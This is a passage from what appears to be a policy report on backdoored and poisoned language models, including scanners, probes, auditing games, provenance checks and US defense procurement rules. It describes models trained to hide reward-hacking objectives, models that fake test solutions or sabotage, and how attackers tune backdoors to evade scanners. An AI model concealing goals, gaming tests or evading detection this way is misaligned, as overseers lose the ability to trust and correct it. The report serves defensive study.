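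None of the 11 defenses applied to the data reliably stopped this. One used an AI model that had been given the method and the subject, but it flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned answers. After training on the rest, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom 56 percent of the time. Having another model reword every answer reduced this only to 44 percent.

Draganov and colleagues studied the spread of a fondness for Britain, which is very different from sabotage, and did not test whether bad coding habits spread the same way. Unlike in Souly's result, the attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Most of the training sets in the study were entirely poisoned, so a few planted web pages would probably not be enough.

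The method better suits someone who supplies a whole training set, or whose model others use for distillation. The Llama model that CrowdStrike tested had been trained on R1's outputs and shared R1's coding flaws. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that a company could carefully inspect such outputs before training on them and still miss what they pass on.

### Who could plant a backdoor in practice

Developers, insiders with access to training, and governments that can give developers orders have the most control. They can choose the data, check that the trigger works, and keep training until the model passes ordinary tests.

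Someone who retrains an open-weight model has nearly as much control over it as the original developer and needs far less computing power. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models for one study and downloaded two more backdoored models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. An attacker could upload a poisoned model there and advertise it as, for example, an improved version for reading network logs. Its fingerprint would not match the original model's, but buyers would expect that of any retrained model. They would have to find out who retrained it and on what data.

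An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages has the least control. One person can easily write 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found it practical to tamper with public web data. But the outsider cannot ensure that a developer collects the pages, test whether the poisoning worked, or stop later training from weakening its effect. The pages might also end up in the training data of models that the outsider's own country uses. An attacker could also work through the contractors who write examples for later training, although researchers have studied that route less.

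### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and in February 2026 they released a method for scanning a model's weights for backdoors. Microsoft bases it on three signs:

- Poisoned models leak the text that poisoned them. Language models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored ones often repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included, more readily than clean ones.
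- A trigger changes how a model processes its input. Models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of the input influences the rest. The parts of a trigger influence one another strongly, but the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
- Triggers are fuzzy, so part of one often works. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

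The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks each token.
2. Search the results for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. Cut those strings into short sequences and score each one by placing it in front of ordinary questions.
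4. Take the ten most suspicious sequences and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's behavior.

The score for a candidate x, averaged over the questions, is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζB(x)

where A is how much attention the question pays to the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and B is the log-probability of the answer it would have given without the candidate. (H also includes small corrections for empty or repetitive output.) The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should make all three low, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

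Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. But with a clean sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none.

The insecure-code results matter more for network defense. The scanner detected five of six models, including one where the trigger it found worked but did not resemble the real one. This is encouraging, but all six models came from just two original models, the larger with 8 billion weights, so the evidence is too limited to estimate a detection rate.

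The final step also requires a way to recognize sabotage. For code, the researchers used a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. The 43 percent increase that CrowdStrike measured in R1 would not have reached that threshold. A backdoor that made a model overlook one rare flaw while reviewing other people's code would not reach it either, and finding it would take a different test, designed by someone who had thought of that possibility.

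Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with fixed responses, and may miss other kinds. Backdoors also don't always respond to approximate versions of their trigger. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that mostly ignored similar phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to do this.

Scanners can also do worse when someone other than their inventors tests them. Two scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, had nearly perfect scores according to their developers. When Microsoft tested them on its own backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT caught 77 percent and ICLScan 42 percent, compared with 83 percent for Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft had an interest in its scanner doing well, and that scanner may well lose some accuracy on backdoors that other people design.

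### Larger models and broader triggers

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. A full run of Microsoft's scanner would try many more settings, but a broad topic has no fixed phrase for the model to memorize and repeat, so the scanner would have less to find.

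Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to find out what kind of prompt set it off by examining the model's internal workings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In the widest recent test, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what misbehavior to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. Their most successful method, also the crudest, was to try about 24,000 tokens one at a time and rank them by how often each produced the misbehavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

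However, the researchers always put the real trigger on the list. A defender could not be sure of having it there, especially if the trigger were a phrase of several tokens. More sophisticated methods, which use the weights to work toward a trigger step by step, never found the real trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make the model misbehave although nobody planted them.

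Some of the results are good news for users of large models. One backdoor made the model with 70 billion weights label unsafe messages safe at least 83 percent of the time when the trigger was present. No token had a comparable effect on the clean version. A similar backdoor in a model that sorts security alerts could let malware through, and this kind of search might find the backdoor if its trigger were a single token.

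Another backdoor made models speak badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. It had no trigger word, so someone who did not already suspect it would struggle to find it by trying tokens. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation. A state might want a model to misbehave only when it appears to be working on a military network.

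Broad triggers can spread beyond the intended topic, which is a drawback for attackers. When Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor using various names for Joe Biden, it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Planting backdoors sometimes changed scores on ordinary tests too, by up to 10 percentage points on a test of truthfulness. But the researchers measured that change against clean versions of the same models, which a government buying a finished model would rarely have.

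A working trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that trigger-like flaws are widespread in AI models that analyze code, mainly because of biases in their training data. An agency that found one would still have to decide whether it was sabotage or an accident. That distinction matters a great deal for accusing a foreign government, though it may not matter much for deciding whether to use the model.

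### Testing without the weights

Customers of a hosted model can't run Microsoft's scanner. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a method that needs only text. They asked a model an ordinary question, used its answer as the next prompt, and repeated this up to ten times. The conversation tends to drift toward the material used in retraining, which may include the trigger.

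The experiment used 20 starting questions on six backdoored models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights. The method set off a backdoor in five of the six models, sometimes from a question about coffee or the weather. Repeating the same question set off a backdoor in only one. Only 23 of the 120 conversations reached a backdoor, so the method depends on trying many questions.

The count of five detections slightly overstates how well the method works. For one of the five models, Llama-3.2, the method triggered the backdoor once but raised two false alarms on the clean version, so a tester could not have told the backdoored version from the clean one. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but this cutoff needs testing on new models.

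The backdoors were also unusually easy to recognize because they printed explicit malicious messages, which a program could find by searching for keywords. A slightly weakened patch would contain no such message. The method is a low-effort first check on a model that a stranger has retrained, but it provides little assurance about a model from a capable state.

### Catching a backdoor as it activates

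An agency that runs its own copy of a model can also monitor the values computed inside the model as it works. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to recognize the pattern that appears when a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in tests on sleeper agents, probes rated a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. Some of these probes worked without any examples of the trigger.

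*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports nearly perfect separation, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when given a trigger. Suppressing particular internal features sometimes stopped the switch. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behavior, so being able to detect a backdoor does not necessarily mean being able to disable it.

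Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender checking a new model does not have. This is a serious problem before purchase but a smaller one in operation, because the attacker will eventually supply the trigger. The probe then has to raise the alarm before the model acts, without raising too many false alarms. On a network with a million alerts a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to check.

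### The auditing game

A model can have a hidden objective without a trigger. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing how it had been trained. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the trainers instilled this objective. They first had the model read documents describing about 50 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these quirks and, finally, to hide that it was doing so. In the replication, the model ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries.

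*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Later experiments give some idea of what access an auditor needs. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42 percent of the time. The most important tools were one for examining the model's internal workings and one for searching its training data. A government with an open-weight model can use the first but usually not the second, and with a hosted model it normally has neither.

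The 2025 replication used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Once the model had learned to hide its objective, questioning almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew what it was. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a quirk, but they knew what they were looking for and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

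*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, also based on Llama 3.3, with 14 hidden behaviors between them. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of the guesses was right 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many openings for the suspect model to continue.

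Tools that read the model's internal values did worse than that, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. A likely explanation is that the game's original model had learned from documents describing the behavior. In *AuditBench*, internal tools helped with some models trained on documents, but not with those trained on example conversations. The hardest group had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The success rate for that group averaged 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a newer model might well do better.

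Models that don't hide their behavior are much easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and cleared two harmless ones.

A trigger makes hidden behavior even harder to detect in an audit. Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a planted bias in favor of Ronald Reagan, and a second AI model judged whether anything was wrong. It flagged the biased models every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30 percent of the time. It did substantially worse on models whose planted opinion appeared only after a trigger.

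These games are more relevant to unintended goals than scanners are. An unintended goal may have no trigger for a scanner to find, but an auditor can still look for a pattern in the model's behavior. The games are still an imperfect guide, because a goal that emerges by accident may be spread more widely through the model than one researchers add on purpose.

### Why a state's backdoor could be harder to find

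The detection rates in these studies are for backdoors that researchers planted, usually by briefly retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *AuditBench* cites evidence that such retraining changes a small part of the model in ways that are easy to read. A state that controlled a developer could instead mix the behavior into months of ordinary training, and its model would be much larger than the ones Microsoft scanned.

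Microsoft has published how its scanner works, so a state attacker could run a similar scan before releasing a model and keep adjusting the model until it passed, as malware authors do with antivirus software. But hiding a backdoor can weaken it or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried training models to keep their internal behavior on ordinary prompts close to that of a clean copy. Some backdoors that changed the tone of answers survived this training. Most of those that disabled refusals became too weak to be useful, and at 8 billion weights the training badly damaged the models. A state could make many more attempts than an academic team, but it might still fail.

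Real sabotage would probably also be rarer and subtler than the sabotage in experiments. Researchers need an effect that appears often enough to measure, such as a doubling of insecure code. An intelligence service might be satisfied with one missed flaw in one important program, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

Backdoors are presumably also much rarer in practice than in these experiments, where most of the models had one. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 models and ten have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would find about nine of the ten, along with about 100 false alarms. Only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor, and someone would have to investigate every flagged model.

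Open-weight models give defenders one lasting advantage because an agency can keep the file and scan it again whenever better tools appear. A backdoor therefore has to evade future scanners as well as those its makers could test against. Customers of hosted models have no copy to scan.

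## Ways to verify which model was supplied

A scan or test result applies only to the model examined. To rely on that result, an agency has to know that it is running the same model and, ideally, who made the model and what it was built from. Cryptography can show almost beyond doubt that a file has not changed. A model's origins are much harder to establish, because the evidence comes either from the supplier's records or from statistical tests.

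### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an intruder who can replace a model on a download site can often replace the hash published beside it too.

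A digital signature solves this problem. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. According to OpenSSF, it treats all of a model's files as one unit. It works as follows:

1. The supplier computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The supplier lists each file's name next to its hash.
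3. The supplier signs the whole list with a private key and publishes the signature in a separate file.
4. The customer checks the signature with the supplier's public key. This fails if anyone has altered the list.
5. The customer computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. This fails if anyone has altered a file.

The customer also needs to know whose key signed the model. Suppliers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a free public signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* recommends Sigstore's "keyless" signing for its ease of use. The supplier logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no long-term key to steal. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign as the supplier. An attacker can also validly sign a tampered model under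 another name, so a customer who checks the signature but not the signer's name can't tell whether the supplier signed the model.

A signature can confirm that a model's files came from the supplier unchanged, but it can't show how the model will behave. If Anthropic signed and released its sleeper agent that writes insecure code when triggered by a date, every customer's checks would succeed because the files would be the ones Anthropic made. A model that had accidentally learned a goal would also pass, and even its supplier might not know about the goal.

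### Build records and bills of materials

Two other documents describe how a supplier made a model. A build record describes the process, and a bill of materials lists the datasets, earlier models and software used to make it, according to a developer who posts on GitHub as ralphbean.

| Document | What it lists | Who vouches for it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature file | Every file and its hash | Whoever holds the signing key | How the supplier made the files |
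| Build record | The build system, its inputs and its steps | The supplier or its build system | Unlogged steps, and whether the inputs were poisoned |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets, earlier models and software | Usually the supplier | Anything the supplier hides or does not know about |

A build system can write and sign its record automatically, which makes it harder for an employee to falsify the record later. Automatic signing gives little protection if intruders control the build system, as they did at SolarWinds. Signing a bill of materials proves who issued it, but a supplier can leave a Chinese base model off the list and still sign it. ralphbean asked whether a model's signature should cover the hashes of the build record and the bill of materials. If it doesn't, someone could remove or replace either document without invalidating the signature.

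South Korea has demanded stronger evidence in its competition to develop a national AI model. Newsspace reports that the science ministry accepts a model as trained from scratch if its weights started at random values and if the complete training log and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) have been verified. This evidence is much harder to fake than a list of what went into the model, because the checkpoints have to show a believable progression from random weights to the finished model.

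The rule has already helped one company. The head of a rival startup alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Upstage held a public verification in response, and the accuser apologized, according to Digital Today.

### Malicious files and borrowed names

Many models used to come in Python's pickle format, one of the file formats that can run code when loaded. In 2024 the security firm JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that took hidden actions when loaded, according to Dan Goodin in Ars Technica. Most looked like harmless demonstrations, but about ten compromised the user's machine.

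Later that year, Forbes reported that another firm, Protect AI, had found more than 3,000 malicious files on the site. Some attackers had posed as well-known companies. A fake account for the genetic testing company 23andMe offered a model that searched for cloud passwords, and the model was downloaded thousands of times.

Hugging Face scans uploads, but in 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had evaded the scanner because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way. Safetensors, a file format Hugging Face developed, is more dependable than scanning because it stores only the weights and a description of them, with no instructions to run. It does not prevent a backdoor in the weights themselves, and some models still require the user to download separate program code.

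A correct name can also lead to the wrong model. In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, a stranger could sometimes register the same account name and upload a different model under it. Software that fetched the model by name would then get the stranger's version. The researchers used this method to run their own code on cloud services from Google and Microsoft. An agency can avoid this problem by requesting a model by its hash or by checking for the original developer's signature.

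### Comparing weights

Comparing two models' weights can often reveal that one descends from the other. Models trained from different random starting values end up with unrelated weights in corresponding positions, while further training of an existing model usually changes each weight only slightly. A hash cannot reveal descent because any further training changes it.

One simple measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, it is

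Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²) )

Identical lists score 1, and long lists of unrelated random numbers centered on zero score close to 0. Naver Cloud, another entrant in South Korea's competition, had a vision encoder (the part that turns images into numbers) whose weights scored 0.995 against those of Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. The license allowed Naver to use Qwen's encoder freely. But the government dropped the company in January 2026 because it had not trained its model from newly initialized weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Some people in the industry objected that the original guidelines had not explicitly required this.

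A company could hide its model's ancestry from a simple comparison of weights by shuffling the neural network's units and adjusting the next layer to match. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the model still gives exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for scoring whether two models are related. On small models, including GPT-2, it perfectly separated retrained, merged and compressed descendants from unrelated models, and disguises that preserved a model's behavior did not change the score. In a test involving Llama 2, it also correctly sorted ten public models, three related and seven unrelated. The score is symmetric, so it shows that two models are related but not which came first.

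*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate how likely it is that two models resemble each other by chance. The researchers simulate copies of one model that would be equally plausible if it had been trained independently, then check whether the real model resembles the suspected relative more than the copies do. If the real model ranks first against 99 copies, the chance of that by luck is one in a hundred. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. They could also tell which parts of a model came from another, as with the smaller Llama 3.2 model that Meta made by cutting down Llama 3.1.

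These results are impressive, but the tests require both models' weights, which a company selling a hosted product will rarely share voluntarily. The tests also do not detect distillation. Thakur and Khoury's method classifies a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher. This is correct for the weights, but the student may have acquired behaviors from the teacher.

### Comparing outputs

A customer without the weights can compare how two models answer. The best-known method comes from Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send both models thousands of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and record the first token of each answer. For T prompts x₁ to x_T, the similarity of suspected parent f and suspected child g is

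μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

which is simply the share of prompts on which they choose the same token.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated "control" models, and conclude that f is the parent only if μ is significantly higher than the agreement rate for every control. If a suspect agrees with f on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

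In trials on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts uncovered more derived models but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

The choice of controls is critical. With only four random controls, 55 percent of positive results were correct in one collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10 percent were correct in a more varied collection. A test of a cybersecurity model would need other cybersecurity models as controls, or shared expertise could look like evidence that one model was derived from another.

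Training data causes a similar problem, because models from two developers who collect much the same web pages could look related even if the developers never shared any weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models by the tokens they tended to produce. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models retrained from the same base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary reduced these figures to 0.35 and 0.33.

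*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might catch a student copying. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the researchers select 40 on which the original model confidently chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. In one example, a descendant of a Qwen model matched the original on 39 of the 40, while a separately trained Qwen model matched it on 10.

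Across 770 pairs of models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The 2025 test by Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4 percent at the same false positive rate. The older test did no better than chance when the original was a raw model and many of the suspect models used a chat format, as is common in commercial products. When every model received plain prompts, the older test ranked the pairs slightly better overall, but Stemma still found more of the related pairs at the 1 percent false positive rate.

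False alarms add up here, as they do with backdoor scanners. An agency that checked 1,000 products against 50 forbidden models would make 50,000 comparisons, and at a 1 percent error rate it could expect about 500 false alarms. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by considering all the candidates together. Its method takes the candidate that most resembles the suspect and, if it stands out significantly from the rest, moves it to a list of likely ancestors, then repeats this until no candidate stands out. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, the method found both 96 percent of the time and listed 2.1 models on average. None of the models in the study had more than 3 billion weights.

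None of these output tests is designed for a supplier that is trying to evade it. A supplier could add noise to the model's answers, retrain the model heavily, or detect the test questions and answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a model on the public set they take their questions from, and suggest private questions as one remedy.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

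In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. According to VentureBeat, Cursor did not mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in China. A developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own server, where he could read the model's ID.

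Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a vice president, Lee Robinson, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending Kimi K2.5 with further training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning for work as an agent. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and confirmed an authorized commercial partnership, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*. Cursor had permission to use Kimi, but its customers did not know they were buying a product built on it.

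The developer was lucky that Cursor had left a revealing label in its traffic, because Cursor could easily have changed it. Outsiders could not have compared the weights instead, because Cursor sells access to the model through its own software. They could have tried comparing outputs, but the studies above tested models with at most 14 billion weights. Composer 2.5, a later version with the same base, has about 1.04 trillion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor also trained the model far more heavily than most people who adapt an open-weight model, which could make the base harder to recognize.

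If researchers later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a government agency using Composer 2 would need to know that it might be affected. The DHS order would not have prompted Cursor to disclose that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, because the order does not cover Moonshot. But knowing this would reveal little about any goals that Composer 2 learned during Cursor's own reinforcement learning. An agency would have to investigate those separately.

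### Distillation in both directions

In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, and outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the allegation about K2 is correct, Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model trained partly on an American model's outputs.

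The agencies make similar allegations about DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They describe companies buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing subscriptions among teams of developers, and getting models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning.

In the advisory, the agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, or they may have confused the dates. Either way, the list is not a reliable record of which models were used to train any particular DeepSeek model. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present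 no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the distillation, only the inference that Beijing was probably aware of it.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected earlier American accusations, saying they lacked any actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it didn't name any or offer evidence.

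NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for users they suspect of distillation. SecureWorld explains that this can mean shallower reasoning, and that the company would not tell the user. A defender who sends a hosted model millions of security alerts could resemble a distiller and might receive worse answers without knowing it. The model's name and version number might stay the same, so a government customer should get a written promise that its supplier will not alter responses to its accounts in this way.

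### Enforcing a ban on derived models

DHS's order against DeepSeek also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026) calls tracking these products a major challenge in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. How well a government could enforce such a rule depends mostly on what kind of derivation the rule covers.

Unmodified copies are easy to identify by their hashes, even if the seller has renamed them. A government can check for retrained copies by comparing weights if the contract requires the supplier to give it access. Suppliers could let inspectors do this on site, so that the weights never leave the building. South Korea's experience with Naver suggests that such a rule can work when the government has something the company wants and can examine the weights.

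If the product is hosted and the supplier won't cooperate, the government can use only the output tests. These would miss some derived models and implicate some innocent companies, and a determined supplier might evade them. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's results as the sole basis for enforcement. It would be more sensible to use the results to decide which suppliers to question.

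Distillation is the hardest case to verify, since the student need not share any weights with its teacher. Similar answers might come from similar training data rather than distillation. The experiments with a planted fondness for Britain also showed that filtering the teacher's answers does not reliably remove its traits. Investigators would do better to look for purchase records, stored training data and the teacher company's account logs. But anyone can run DeepSeek's open weights privately, so DeepSeek would have no logs of that use to share.

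A literal ban on everything derived from DeepSeek would also cover far too much. People have posted large amounts of R1's writing online, so any developer that trains on recent web pages has probably collected some of it. The ban could then apply to most new American models, including those agencies would buy as replacements.

A narrower rule could forbid products that contain DeepSeek's weights or a retrained version of them, and require suppliers to disclose any deliberate distillation. Suppliers would have to name their base models in a signed declaration, with penalties for lying, and keep their training logs and checkpoints. A company wrongly flagged by a test could use those records to clear itself, as Upstage did.

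## Procurement rules for AI in defense and government networks

A government can demand a supplier's training logs, test results or a signed declaration only if a law or contract entitles it to them. In the United States, most of the new requirements come from the defense act for fiscal year 2026, two presidential directives of June 2026, and a contract clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. Most of these requirements concern the supplier's security, nationality or data handling, and a few concern how the model behaves.

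### The 2026 defense act

Apart from restricting DeepSeek, the act sets rules for how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies secure and test AI. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI the Pentagon uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's purchasing rules so that any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a Pentagon contract has to follow those standards. They cover model weights, training data, source code and the software that evaluates whether a model is trustworthy. The strictest standards are for the systems that foreign hackers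 would most like to reach, and must give protection similar to that of a national security system.

These standards address theft, tampering, disloyal insiders and data poisoning. The section requires security in proportion to the harm that would result if someone stole the AI or tampered with it, a measure that does not cover a model that behaves badly without any interference. The section also does not bind a developer that only posts weights online, because that developer has no Pentagon contract, though it would bind a contractor that hosted those weights.

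Section 1533 deals more with how models behave. It requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security, development documents and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then apply this method to every major AI system, meaning one that at least 500 people in the department use each year. Congress set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. That could easily happen in cyber defense, where a dozen operators might run an agent that can change firewalls across a whole network.

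Three more sections cover the intelligence agencies:

- Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, including weaknesses in the AI supply chain.
- Section 6602 requires each agency to track the safety, efficacy and trustworthiness of the AI it buys or builds, as Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, explains. It also orders model contract terms that would make agencies less dependent on suppliers' proprietary information. Agencies do not have to use them, according to WilmerHale.
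- Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI and policies for running publicly available models on classified systems. The uses that WilmerHale lists are translation and recognizing objects in images, not network defense.

### What the Pentagon has done so far

The Pentagon had to set up the section 1533 team by June 1, 2026. The section 1512 policy and a progress update to Congress on section 1513 were both due on June 16. The act gives no date for the section 1513 framework, and Basumallik and colleagues were still discussing it as future work in July. The assessment method is due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028, by which time suppliers will have replaced most of today's models. The Pentagon reports on this work to Congress but need not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work is finished just because a deadline has passed.

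Section 1513 requires nothing of suppliers until the Pentagon writes the section's framework into its purchasing rules. In July the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, revised its rules on contractors' information security and supply chains. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) lists the orders and memos that the revision carries out, and section 1513 is not among them.

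The same revision weakened the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. Congress had told the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programs where it could, and named this one. The program's second phase, due to begin in November 2026, would have required many contractors to use an outside assessor. On July 13, the Pentagon suspended that phase and told its buyers to accept self-assessments. Contractors must still meet the underlying security standard, but for now they mostly assess their own compliance.

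Kraus sees a wider mismatch between the act's cautious sections and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how well a model's aims match what its makers and users want, so the Pentagon was explicitly accepting some risk from learned goals in exchange for speed. That trade-off may be defensible for drafting memos, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that controls a live network, and section 1533 leaves the Pentagon plenty of room to write a lenient test. Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon agree more about cybersecurity, so sections 1512 and 1513 would be the most likely to produce strict rules.

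### Executive order 14409 and the memorandum that followed

President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order promotes AI as a tool of cyber defense. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to expand AI-enabled defensive services and to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get access to advanced models. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

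For the models themselves, the order sets up a voluntary review:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".
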